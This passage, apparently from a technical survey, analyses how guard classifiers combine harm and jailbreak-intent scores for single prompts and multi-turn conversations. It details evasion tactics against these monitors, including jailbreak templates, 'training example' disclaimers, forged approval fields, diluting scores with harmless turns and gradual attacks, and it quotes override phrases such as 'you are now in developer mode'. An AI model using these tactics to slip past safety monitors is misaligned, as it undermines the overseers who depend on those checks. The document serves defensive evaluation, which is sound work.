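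The two tests in the example have only four possible outcomes, so their ratios are easy to calculate if errors are independent:

| Intent test | Harm test | Share of attacks | Share of harmless prompts | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 42% | 0.02% | 2,100 |
| Flag | Pass | 18% | 0.98% | 18 |
| Pass | Flag | 28% | 1.98% | 14 |
| Pass | Pass | 12% | 97.02% | 0.12 |

With a high cutoff, the best rule flags only the first row, the joint condition. Lowering the cutoff adds the second row, which makes the rule the same as the intent test alone, and then the third, which makes it the override rule. Barreno and colleagues proved that joint and override rules are always among the best rules when the tests are independent and each is better than chance.

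Dependence between the tests can change this. In their counterexample, which uses an invented distribution, requiring flags from both tests catches 32.5% of the positive cases, while requiring a flag from the first and a pass from the second catches 37.5%. Each rule has 10% false positives. Each test alone is better than chance, but once the first has flagged a case, a flag from the second is evidence that the case is harmless. No weighted vote with positive weights can express the better rule.

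The probability that a prompt is an attack, given its scores, rises whenever L rises. A threshold on that probability therefore gives the same best set of rules as a threshold on L. McIntosh and Pepe (2002) showed this for disease screening in *Combining several screening tests*. According to *Know When to Abstain* (2025), any score that ranks cases in the same order as L is equally good, so a classifier doesn't need to output L itself.

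The lemma also extends to rules that may leave an uncertain band of cases undecided. According to *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), if such a rule must limit both kinds of error among the cases it decides, the best form has two cutoffs on the likelihood ratio.

### A staircase and a curve

With a on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical axis, the best rule flags everything beyond a boundary along which L is constant. This boundary is usually curved. A tiered rule's boundary is a staircase because its thresholds produce only horizontal and vertical edges. Adding steps makes the staircase follow the curve more closely but requires more thresholds.

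An invented case shows how much each step can gain. Suppose the chance that an attack scores below x is x³ on either scale, and the chance that a harmless prompt scores at least x is (1 − x)³. If the two scores are independent within each group, then

L(a, h) = [a·h / ((1 − a)(1 − h))]²

For a false positive rate of 1%, the best boundary runs through the points (0.30, 0.87), (0.50, 0.75), (0.63, 0.63) and (0.90, 0.25), where the first number in each pair is the score *a*. The table compares this boundary with simpler rules that have the same false positive rate. The staircases use the best thresholds that are symmetric in the two scores.

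| Rule | Numbers to choose | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0.78 | 1 | 52% |
| Either score ≥ 0.83 | 2 | 68% |
| Both scores ≥ 0.54 | 2 | 72% |
| Either score ≥ 0.88, or both ≥ 0.56 | 4 | 79% |
| Either score ≥ 0.91, or one ≥ 0.70 and the other ≥ 0.44 | 6 | 81% |
| a + h ≥ 1.24 | 2 (a weight and a threshold) | 83% |
| The best curve | | 84% |

Adding an override to the joint condition gains 7 percentage points, while the next step gains only about 2. A simple sum does better than all the staircases in this example, partly because the scores are independent, equally informative and smoothly distributed. If attacks were concentrated in separate corners of the chart, the sum's straight-line boundary would fit them badly.

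Logistic regression is a standard way to learn such a sum from labelled examples. It estimates the probability p that a prompt is an attack from

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·a + b₂·h

and chooses the three values of b that best fit the examples. A threshold on p then gives a straight boundary. If the inputs are log(a / (1 − a)) and log(h / (1 − h)) instead of the raw scores, the same method can reproduce the best curve in the invented case exactly.

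The main argument for logistic regression is that it uses data efficiently. Every labelled example helps to set the same few weights, whereas the position of a threshold depends mostly on the few examples near it. The difference grows with the number of categories. DuoGuard has one jailbreak score and eleven harm scores, so logistic regression would need twelve weights and a constant. A rule with an override for each score and eleven joint conditions, each pairing the jailbreak score with one harm score, would need 34 thresholds.

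Learning the best response to every possible combination of flags takes even more data. Twelve yes-or-no tests have 4,096 possible outcomes, and many might never appear in a training set. Barreno and colleagues could compute the best rules for 20 classifiers within a minute, but they estimated that 40 would take almost a year and a half. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion* points out that turning scores into flags also discards information. A score just above a threshold then counts the same as one far above it.

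Tiers are useful because people can read and adjust them. An operator can see which condition flagged a prompt, lower the threshold for self-harm without changing how the system treats weapons, and send different categories to different teams. An operator can also combine the two methods, using a learned score for most decisions and a few overrides for the most serious harms, where a weighted average might let through a prompt with only one high score.

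In *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer*, Etzioni, Kooperberg and colleagues (2003) developed a method that searches for the best "and-or" rules, which they wrote that doctors prefer because they are simple and easy to interpret. Their data came from 429 men who were later diagnosed with prostate cancer and 1,640 who were not. The usual rule, a single threshold on a blood protein, caught 33.6% of the cancers with 9.5% false positives. A rule with two joint conditions, which also used the proportion of the protein in its free form, caught 34.3% with 5.9% false positives.

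Across all thresholds, however, the combined rules raised the chance of ranking a cancer case above a healthy man only from 0.747 to 0.752, a difference that was not statistically significant. Etzioni and colleagues chose the rules on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest to guard against overfitting. A second score may help at one false positive rate and add little at others, so a comparison should use the rate at which the system will operate.

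### The cost of testing every turn

A system that checks every message and flags the conversation after any single flag is an override rule over time. If each turn of a harmless conversation has a false positive rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n turns is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign turns and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a benign 20-turn conversation at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the rate for the whole conversation at 1%, the operator would have to cut the rate per turn to about 0.05%, which usually means a higher threshold and more missed attacks.

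Without independence, the false-alarm rate for 20 turns could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. It would be near 1% if the same few users triggered almost all the flags, for example because they role-play throughout. Assuming independence therefore gives a fairly pessimistic estimate of false alarms. It also overestimates how many attacks are caught. If each turn of an attack had an independent 10% chance of detection, a system would catch 88% of 20-turn attacks, but an attacker who keeps every message below the threshold triggers no flags, while harmless users still trigger false alarms.

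Measured false positive rates per conversation can be high. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) applied this any-turn rule to conversations from the dataset of Gibbs and colleagues. One existing classifier flagged every harmless conversation. The paper's own detector flagged 51% of them when it scored each message alone and 22% when it also read the user's earlier messages. The extra context also reduced its miss rate from 6.3% to 4.2%. A false positive rate per message would have hidden much of this problem. *Conf-Guard*, which offers statistical guarantees for its error rates, counts false alarms per conversation.

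By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the rule that catches the most attacks at a given false positive rate flags conversations whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. If turns are independent within attacks and within harmless conversations, the ratio for a whole conversation is the product of the ratios for its turns. Five turns that are each 1.5 times as common in attacks as in harmless conversations have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, though none is suspicious alone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best rule adds the turns' log-likelihood ratios instead of testing each turn separately.

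*SafeDream* (2026) uses a version of this called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each turn, the system updates a total G:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ)

Here Λ_t is log(r / (1 − r)) for the turn's risk score r, and κ is the average of Λ_t in harmless conversations. The total stays near zero in ordinary chat and climbs when scores are repeatedly above average. Under standard assumptions, CUSUM gives the shortest detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. But it counts each turn as separate evidence, so it can overstate the evidence when turns are dependent, such as five messages in the same fictional voice.

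### Base rates and costs

The drop in precision when attacks are rare follows from a short formula. If π is the share of traffic that consists of attacks, precision is

π·R / (π·R + (1 − π)·F)

This formula does not need independence, provided that R and F are the measured rates of the whole rule. *Peak + Accumulation*, a 2026 paper on scoring conversations, reports that its method caught 534 of 588 attacks and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, for a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.2%. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 82% on that test set. It would fall to 7% if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, and to below 1% if one in 10,000 were.

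In the example with two tests, if one in 1,000 prompts is an attack, the override rule has a precision of 3% and the joint condition has a precision of 68%. The 68% depends heavily on the tests being independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the joint condition's precision falls to 7%, barely better than the 6% of the intent test alone.

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what each error costs. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm, and let p be the probability that a prompt is an attack. Passing the prompt has an expected cost of p·C_M, and flagging it costs (1 − p)·C_F. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

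p ≥ C_F / (C_F + C_M)

This threshold comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a developer can use such a threshold without tuning only if the model's probabilities are accurate and the data are representative. About 2% of the prompts that score 0.02 must be attacks, and many classifiers' scores do not meet this condition.

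The same rule in terms of the likelihood ratio is

L ≥ (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π) / π

In the example, the choice between the rules can depend on how much worse the operator estimates a miss to be than a false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio cutoff is 999/50, or about 20. Only prompts that both tests flag have a ratio that high, so the joint condition ("and") minimizes expected harm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the cutoff drops to about 10, and the override rule ("or") minimizes expected harm.

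The cost rule holds whether or not the tests are independent, but it needs correct ratios. If the tests have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio for prompts that both flag falls from 2,100 to 74, and the ratio for prompts that only the intent test flags rises from 18 to 24. At the cutoff of 20, the rule then flags exactly the prompts that the intent test flags, so the operator doesn't need the harm test for this decision.

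## Tests on single prompts: does an adversarial-intent score add anything?

The most direct way to measure what an intent score adds is to compare decision rules with and without it on the same model's outputs. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small guard model that labels both harm and jailbreak strategies. Adding the jailbreak labels to its basic safety label raised average F1 by only 0.2 percentage points, and adding them to a rule that already used harm categories lowered it by 0.4 points. Other experiments on single prompts help explain why the gain was so small and where an intent score might be worth more.

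### Four override rules on one model

GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, far fewer than most guard models, and produces all its labels in one pass over the text. For a user's prompt, it gives three kinds of label:

- safe or unsafe
- one or more of 14 harm categories, or "benign"
- one or more of 11 jailbreak strategies, such as role-play or a command to ignore earlier instructions, or "benign"

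The model gives each harm and jailbreak label its own probability, and the threshold is 0.5 for all of them. If no label reaches 0.5, the software assigns the most probable one, so a prompt can be flagged with a probability below the threshold. For example, a prompt with 0.30 for violence and 0.25 for "benign" counts as violent.

Zaratiana and colleagues compared four rules on five sets of prompts. All but the first are override rules. The figures are F1 scores in percent:

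| Labels that can flag a prompt | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Safety or jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

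The overrides helped on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. Most prompts in these sets are clearly harmful, so an override, which can only add flags, has few chances to flag a harmless one. On the OpenAI Moderation set, which has more borderline prompts, using all three labels cut F1 by 6.1 points. WildGuardTest is the most relevant of the five sets because it contains both harmful and harmless prompts in jailbreak form. The jailbreak labels changed F1 there by no more than 0.1 points.

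Zaratiana and colleagues' default rule uses the safety label and the harm categories but not the jailbreak strategies. They chose it on the same five sets they used to report the model's performance, so the average of 87.7% may be slightly too high. The table has no confidence intervals, and differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of rule. On the same sets, the averages for other guard models ranged from 69.6% to 89.4%.

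F1 also doesn't show how an override trades missed attacks against false alarms, and the table gives neither rate. Suppose a test has 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. A rule that catches 85 attacks and wrongly flags 10 harmless prompts has an F1 of 87.2%. A rule that catches 90 and wrongly flags 16 has nearly the same F1, 87.4%. But if one live prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the second rule produces about 1,200 more false alarms for each additional attack it catches. An override that leaves F1 unchanged on a test set could therefore do more harm than good in practice, unless a missed attack is extremely harmful.

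### Why the jailbreak labels added so little

One possible explanation is how the training data were labelled. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's training data, which had no labels for jailbreak strategies, so they had GPT-4.1 add these labels, but only to unsafe prompts. They labelled every safe prompt "benign" by default, even if it was written like a jailbreak.

GLiGuard therefore learned to recognise prompts that are both disguised and harmful, whereas an adversarial-intent score would not depend on harm. A label that depends on harm is likely to make many of the same mistakes as the safety label, so an override based on it gains little. Zaratiana and colleagues also suggest that the safety label already catches most jailbreak prompts.

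The training didn't stop GLiGuard from reacting to how a request was framed. In one error that Zaratiana and colleagues inspected, a user told the chatbot to ignore all previous instructions and act as an experienced marketer. GLiGuard flagged this as unethical conduct, one of its harm categories. It also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories, including one about a programmer in a cyberpunk novel who discovers a software vulnerability.

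Zaratiana and colleagues tested only "or" rules with the threshold fixed at 0.5, so it remains unclear whether a joint condition would help. Because GLiGuard provides probabilities, a rule could flag prompts that score at least 0.3 for both a harm category and a jailbreak strategy. Such a rule might catch disguised requests that narrowly miss every 0.5 threshold. The experiment also did not include multi-turn attacks.

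### Harmless questions in jailbreak templates

A detector that has learned to recognise disguise regardless of harm has the opposite problem. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that varies harmfulness and disguise separately. It has 990 plain prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. Some disguises are encodings such as base64, others are fictional templates, and the rest come from a language model that rewrites a request until it works.

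The researchers tested five specialised products and six general-purpose language models. According to CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*, published by the French AI safety centre where two of the researchers work, the general-purpose models received a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. These are some of the results:

| System | Harmful prompts in jailbreak form caught | Plain harmful prompts caught | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
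|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo, running on GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

(The paper's main table seems to have the headings of the first two columns the wrong way round. Its results for individual harm categories show that the very low figures belong to plain prompts.)

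LLM Guard caught about four in five disguised requests but almost no plain ones. Combining it with a harm classifier in an override rule would be promising if it flagged disguised prompts only when they were harmful. But the researchers' blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that most of the specialised systems flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. An override rule would produce all the same false alarms. A joint condition would let the recipe request through because its harm score is low, but the researchers did not test one.

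The benchmark's headline score does not penalise this behaviour. Detection of disguised harmful prompts counts for 25% of the score, detection of plain harmful prompts for 25%, and avoiding false alarms on plain harmless prompts for 50%. Disguised harmless prompts don't count, because Mariaccia and colleagues considered them ambiguous. LLM Guard scored 0.70 out of 1 although it missed nearly every plain harmful prompt.

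GPT-4 outperformed all the specialised systems when asked a single question about harm, with no separate score for intent. A model that can understand a disguised request may have less need for a score that detects the disguise. But GPT-4 caught only 30% of plain prompts seeking expert advice, compared with all of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and a single yes-or-no answer doesn't let the operator set a different threshold for each category.

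The researchers also tried a vote among GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5. If two of the three votes are enough to flag a prompt, the rule is a set of joint conditions linked by "or", because any pair of models can flag it. The vote detected 94% of harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the best single model, and had the second-lowest false positive rate. The test used only 100 prompts, so it shows only a possible benefit from combining opinions. It doesn't show that adding an intent score helps, because all three models answered the same question about harm.

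Specialised systems have improved since these tests, which took place in early 2025. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers on a successor to the benchmark. The best specialised systems now match the best general-purpose models, both catching 93% to 96% of harmful content, and the typical specialised system is about five times as fast.

General-purpose models still do better on jailbreaks. Their median detection rate was higher on three of four datasets, and their median false positive rate was lower. In the newer benchmark, Waibl and colleagues also put 100 harmless requests through nine groups of jailbreak disguises, which gives up to 900 prompts, though these are less informative than 900 separate requests. The benchmark compares complete systems, so it can't show how much any of them would gain from a second score.

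### When disguise lowers the harm score

The best argument for an intent score remains that disguising a request lowers its harm score. Luo, Deng and colleagues measured this effect in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain version and in a jailbreak template. They took a harmfulness score from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, before it began to reply. They then used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether the model's reply was harmful.

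The templates raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 5% to 27%. The score also became worse at separating harmful from harmless requests, with its ROC-AUC falling from 0.936 to 0.803. Luo and colleagues report effects that imply the templates lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised that of harmless requests by about 0.03.

Lowering the harm threshold when a prompt looks like an attack could compensate for this drop. If the threshold were 0.7 for plain prompts, it could be about 0.5 for prompts in a template. This rule would also flag more harmless prompts, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts are closer together when both are in a template. Luo and colleagues did not test such a rule.

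Their most surprising result concerns the attacks that worked. Among the 100 disguised harmful requests, the score tended to be lower for the 27 that succeeded than for the 73 that failed. Its ROC-AUC for picking out the successes was 0.220, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Setting a threshold on harmless prompts gave these results:

| False positive rate | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked |
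|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 31 of 73 | 4 of 27 |
| 11.1% | 59 of 73 | 8 of 27 |

At the stricter threshold, the filter blocked 35% of all attacks but only 15% of those that would have succeeded. Recall on a set of attempted attacks can therefore overstate how much harm a filter prevents. The filter was still better than blocking prompts at random. An operator who wants to identify malicious users may also want to detect failed attempts.

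Few attacks succeeded, and the result depends partly on the model under attack. On Mistral, which already complied with 68% of plain harmful requests, the score was close to chance. It is also uncertain which replies should count as harmful. A second automated judge, Qwen3, confirmed only 14 of the 27 successes, although the reversal was equally strong with its labels. Llama Guard 3, which is separate from the model it protects, did not show the reversal. Its scores identified successful attacks no better than chance in this experiment (0.507) and somewhat better on a sample from WildJailbreak (0.625).

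Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same internal activity to predict whether an attack would succeed. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.930 on the disguised harmful requests, 0.875 on a template type left out of its training, and 0.725 on WildJailbreak. A second score that predicts success could be more useful than one that only recognises jailbreak wording. But the same attack can work on one model and fail on another, so an operator would probably need to retrain such a classifier for each model.

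A fixed harm threshold of 0.5 also worked less well on disguised prompts. F1 was 92.5% on prompts similar to the training data but 55.9% on WildJailbreak. ROC-AUC fell much less, from 0.985 to 0.850, and moving only the threshold raised F1 on WildJailbreak to 66.4%. Some of a harm score's apparent failure on jailbreaks may therefore come from a badly placed threshold, which an operator can correct without adding another score.

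### Attacks on the classifiers themselves

An attacker can also add text to mislead the classifier. Li and colleagues, who compared Jev with other judges, found that the same kind of text can have opposite effects on a harm classifier and an attack detector. They added a sentence to each phishing email saying that it was a training example and not a real attack. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the emails it had flagged before. When they used the sentence in a test of instructions hidden in documents and other tool results, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 100% of the attacks, up from 66%.

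A rule that uses both scores could offset the fall in one with the rise in the other. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two classifiers were doing different tasks. A detector that reacts to the sentence may also flag harmless text that contains it. Prompt Guard 2 could not replace a harm classifier, because its larger version caught only 16% of plain harmful requests.

Jev's tiered rule includes a question about jailbreaks, so it gives some further evidence on intent scores. Without any attack, the rule flagged 79% of harmful requests using Jev's scores and between 79% and 89% using scores from the five general-purpose models. Li and colleagues then forged parts of Jev's structured input, for example by adding a field that marked the content as already approved. None of the eight forgeries got a blocked request through, and two raised the jailbreak probability, by 0.15 and 0.10.

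Similar forgeries did work when Jev had to detect phishing, making it pass 19% to 29% of the emails it had flagged. Li and colleagues think this is because detecting phishing requires an overall judgement, whereas the other task has clear rules. But the phishing test also had no jailbreak question, which could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues did not compare Jev's standard questions with and without the one about jailbreaks, though that would be a simple way to find out.

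The strongest attack on harmful requests kept the request and added a sentence asking only why someone might do such a thing, for a teaching slide. It got past the rule for 56% of the requests that GPT-6 Astra had flagged and 9% of those that Jev had flagged. Passing such a message may not be a mistake, since a general explanation could be harmless. Of the 19 requests that Jev treated more leniently after the attack, 12 moved from block to review and 7 passed, so the review tier kept most of them from going straight to the chatbot.

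### A second check or a lower threshold?

Disguised prompts often receive middling scores. To find difficult prompts, *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) selected those that a group of classifiers had scored between 0.35 and 0.65 for harm, and 70.1% of them were adversarial. An uncertain band sends such prompts to a second check, but lowering the threshold to flag more of them is simpler.

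*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) provides enough detail to compare the two. The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, all written as jailbreaks, so recognising the jailbreak form does not help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The tested model, alias3-micro, can either score a request in about 8 milliseconds or generate a written verdict, which takes more computation.

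In the version with a band, the generated verdict determined the outcome for scores from 0.3 to 0.7. Outside the band, the threshold was 0.2, so a prompt scoring 0.25 was flagged without a second check.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Requests needing a generated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% (14 of 210) | None |
| Score of at least 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% (34 of 210) | None |
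| Band from 0.3 to 0.7 | 94.4% | 14.8% (31 of 210) | About 34% |
| Generated verdict for every request | 96.6% | 14.3% (30 of 210) | All |

The threshold of 0.2 is a fairer comparison for the band than 0.3, because the band flags the same prompts as the 0.2 threshold except those that the second check clears. The band looks like a large improvement in detection when compared with 0.3. On these figures, the model generated verdicts for about 750 prompts and cleared about 25 that the 0.2 threshold would have flagged. Roughly 22 of those were attacks and 3 were harmless.

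The band performed no better than a lower threshold. An operator who used a threshold of 0.2 for a random 85% of requests and 0.3 for the rest would expect to catch 94.5% of attacks and flag 14.8% of harmless prompts. Those rates match the band's without a second check. A single threshold slightly above 0.2 would probably do about as well.

There were only 210 harmless prompts, so each of the higher false positive rates has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the difference of three false alarms could easily be chance. The evidence about missed attacks is stronger because there were 2,000 harmful prompts.

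The result was poor partly because the band began at 0.3. Of the 34 harmless prompts that scored at least 0.2, 20 scored below 0.3, so the rule flagged them without sending them to the second check. Extending the band down to 0.2 might have cleared some of these, but it would have required generating more verdicts. The score and the second check may also have been wrong about many of the same prompts. Generating a verdict for every request did slightly better than the band on both measures, so the band's main benefit here was that it required about two-thirds fewer verdicts.

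### Training a classifier on the user's goal

Developers can also use information about intent to train a classifier instead of computing a separate score. Ferrao and colleagues use "intent" to mean what the user is trying to achieve, not whether they are trying to get around the safeguards. A novelist and an attacker might both ask a chatbot to speak as a murderer, and both prompts could look like jailbreaks, but the users have different goals.

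The researchers asked people to read 1,275 difficult prompts, describe each user's goal in one sentence and decide whether the prompt was harmful. People often disagreed about harm, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions wrote down the user's goal before giving a label, but only one received a reward for describing the goal accurately as well as for choosing the right label. These are their F1 scores in percent:

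| Reward | WildGuardTest | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 87.1 | 90.4 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Correct label and accurate goal | 86.3 | 95.8 | 80.8 | 74.3 | 80.9 | 83.6 |

The average rose by 1.8 points, more than any of GLiGuard's overrides added, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Most of the gain came from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, and ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. F1 fell on WildGuardTest, which includes many jailbreak prompts. Learning to identify the goal therefore seems to have helped mainly with ordinary prompts that are easy to misread. There is no evidence in these results that it made the classifier better at catching jailbreaks.

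Ferrao and colleagues also examined the errors of a simpler version trained only to copy the human descriptions and labels. On WildGuardTest, 69% of its errors were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, often because it treated the cover story as the user's real goal. On ToxicChat, many errors were harmless prompts that it labelled harmful because they contained alarming words. In some of these, it described the harmless goal correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful. Their other training methods corrected many of the errors, but about 30% remained after all three that they examined.

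The final classifier still gives one label, so an operator would have no second threshold to maintain. But changing how much weight the classifier gives to intent would require retraining it. The researchers did not compare this approach with a rule that combines two scores.

### What a single prompt leaves out

All these tests present prompts without the surrounding conversation, which sometimes makes it impossible to tell the right answer. One of GLiGuard's apparent misses was the message "Yes, that is the one", from a longer dialogue. The people who labelled it unsafe had seen the rest of the dialogue, but the model received only this message. GLiGuard has a jailbreak label for attacks that escalate over several turns, but because it processes each prompt separately, it can recognise such an attack only if a single message contains enough evidence of it.

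Single-prompt tests also favour the harm score over the intent score. A harmful test prompt usually contains the whole request, even if a story or a code disguises it, so a good enough harm classifier can detect it. In a gradual attack, no single message may contain the whole request. An intent score could pick up signs that GLiGuard's experiment could not reveal, such as a user returning to the same subject after each refusal.

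Carrying that score forward could also produce more false alarms, as with the fantasy player in the invented example. To measure both effects, researchers need complete conversations from attackers and from harmless users.

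## Tests on recorded conversations: adding up scores across turns

Four papers from 2026 tested ways to give a whole conversation one risk score. *Peak + Accumulation* uses a fixed formula, *SafeDream* keeps a running total, Mishra and colleagues track how the conversation changes, and Hu and colleagues train a network on complete conversations. All four used saved or generated conversations, so no attacker could change tactics after seeing a flag.

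### The limit of an average

Averaging the turn scores smooths out single errors, but a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the turn scores, M the highest of them, and w₁, …, wₙ positive weights. Then

(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) ≤ (w₁M + … + wₙM) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) = M

because replacing every score with M can only raise the total. If M is below the threshold, the average stays below it too, however long the attack continues. A moving average that favours recent turns has the same limit.

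*Peak + Accumulation* gives an example of a weighted average in which the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether the conversation has four turns or forty, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 never flags it. Five of nine hand-written attacks also averaged between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user message in those five contained a suspicious phrase.

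At the same threshold, an average across turns catches no attack that the highest single score would miss. It can still be useful at a lower threshold. If one conversation has four turns that each score 0.5, and another has three turns that score zero and a last turn that scores 0.5, their averages are 0.5 and 0.125, so a threshold of 0.4 would separate them. An operator who applies a threshold meant for single messages to an average can miss attacks that the highest score would catch.

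### Peak plus accumulation

The formula in *Peak + Accumulation* starts from the highest turn score and adds to it. It is meant for firewalls between an application and a chatbot that must decide without running another language model. The firewall searches each user message for phrases in several weighted categories, including role confusion, such as "you are now in developer mode" (0.5), planting instructions for later (0.4), false claims of authority (0.3) and attempts to probe the rules (0.3). A turn's score is the sum of the weights of its matching categories, up to 1.

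The conversation's score is the sum of five terms, also limited to 1:

| Term | Default value |
|---|---|
| Peak | The highest turn score |
| Persistence | ρ × the share of turns that score above zero, with ρ = 0.45 |
| Diversity | 0.15 for each category after the first |
| Escalation | 0.2 if the scores rise at every step over at least three turns |
| Repetition | 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of messages are nearly the same |

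The firewall blocks the request if the total is at least 0.7. The paper works through three conversations:

| Turn scores | Categories | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 | 0.41, allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 | 0.875, block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 | 0.95, block |

Without the bonuses, the formula requires at least 45% of the turns to match if the category's weight is 0.5, 67% if it is 0.4 and 89% if it is 0.3. The formula is therefore a kind of joint condition, in which stronger phrases need less repetition.

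The persistence term uses the share of matching turns, not their number, so a conversation of two turns that each score 0.5 gets the same total, 0.95, as one of twenty such turns. An attacker can also dilute the score by sending two harmless messages before each message that scores 0.5. A third of the turns then match, the total is 0.65, and the attack can continue indefinitely. However, a harmless user who uses one role-play phrase in a two-message conversation scores 0.725, which is enough for a block.

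The repetition bonus equals the threshold of 0.7, so it can block a conversation by itself. Someone who sends four nearly identical long messages, for instance while revising a cover letter, would reach the threshold without using any suspicious phrase.

The formula also depends on most harmless turns scoring exactly zero, as they do with a phrase list. A neural classifier gives almost every message a score slightly above zero. Every turn would then count as a match, and a harmless conversation with a peak of 0.25 would reach 0.70. An operator using the formula with such a classifier would need another threshold to decide which turns count as matches.

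### What the test of the formula measured

The recall of 90.8% and false positive rate of 1.20% given earlier come from 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be 7%, or about 13 false alarms for each attack caught.

The false positive rate is the more credible of the two figures, because 10,000 of the harmless conversations were real chats from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. But the sample excluded chats with any turn marked as toxic, so ordinary traffic might produce more false alarms. The 121 false alarms came from role-play, discussions of what AI can do, and fiction with authority figures.

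The attacks were mostly artificial. The author extracted 5,529 sentences from WildJailbreak that matched four of the detector's own categories, then assembled 579 conversations from them and added nine hand-written ones. The test therefore measures how well the formula combines suspicious phrases in conversations built to contain them, but gives little indication of how often real attackers use such phrases.

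Recall was 0% on two other datasets, one of gradual attacks in the style of Crescendo and one of social engineering. The messages in both use innocent language, so every turn scores zero and the total stays at zero. The paper treats these attacks as out of scope and excludes them from the 90.8% figure.

Raising ρ from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Two categories have a weight of 0.3, and a conversation in which every turn matches one of them scores 0.3 + ρ. That is 0.675 at the lower setting and exactly 0.700 at the higher one, so all these conversations crossed the threshold at once. Real attacks would probably have more varied scores, which would make recall rise more gradually.

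The reported results also seem to cover the whole collection, including the part used for tuning. According to the text, the author tuned the parameters on one part of the data and reported the final results on a separate 20%. But the results table includes all 579 assembled attacks and all 10,000 WildChat conversations, and the chart used to choose ρ has the same totals. With so few parameters and so many harmless chats, this overlap probably made little difference to the false positive rate. It could matter more for recall, since the chosen ρ is just above the jump.

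### A running total with an uncertain band

A cumulative sum avoids the limit of an average because it never divides by the number of turns. *THRD* (2026) also combines evidence across turns, starting from a risk score of 1 to 5 for each one. *SafeDream* applies the CUSUM formula as follows:

1. After each user message, and before the chatbot replies, it reads the internal activity of the chatbot's model. A small network turns this into a risk score r between 0 and 1.
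2. It updates the running total G with the formula given earlier, adding the log-odds of r minus the harmless average and never letting G fall below zero.
3. If G reaches the alarm level A, the chatbot refuses to reply.
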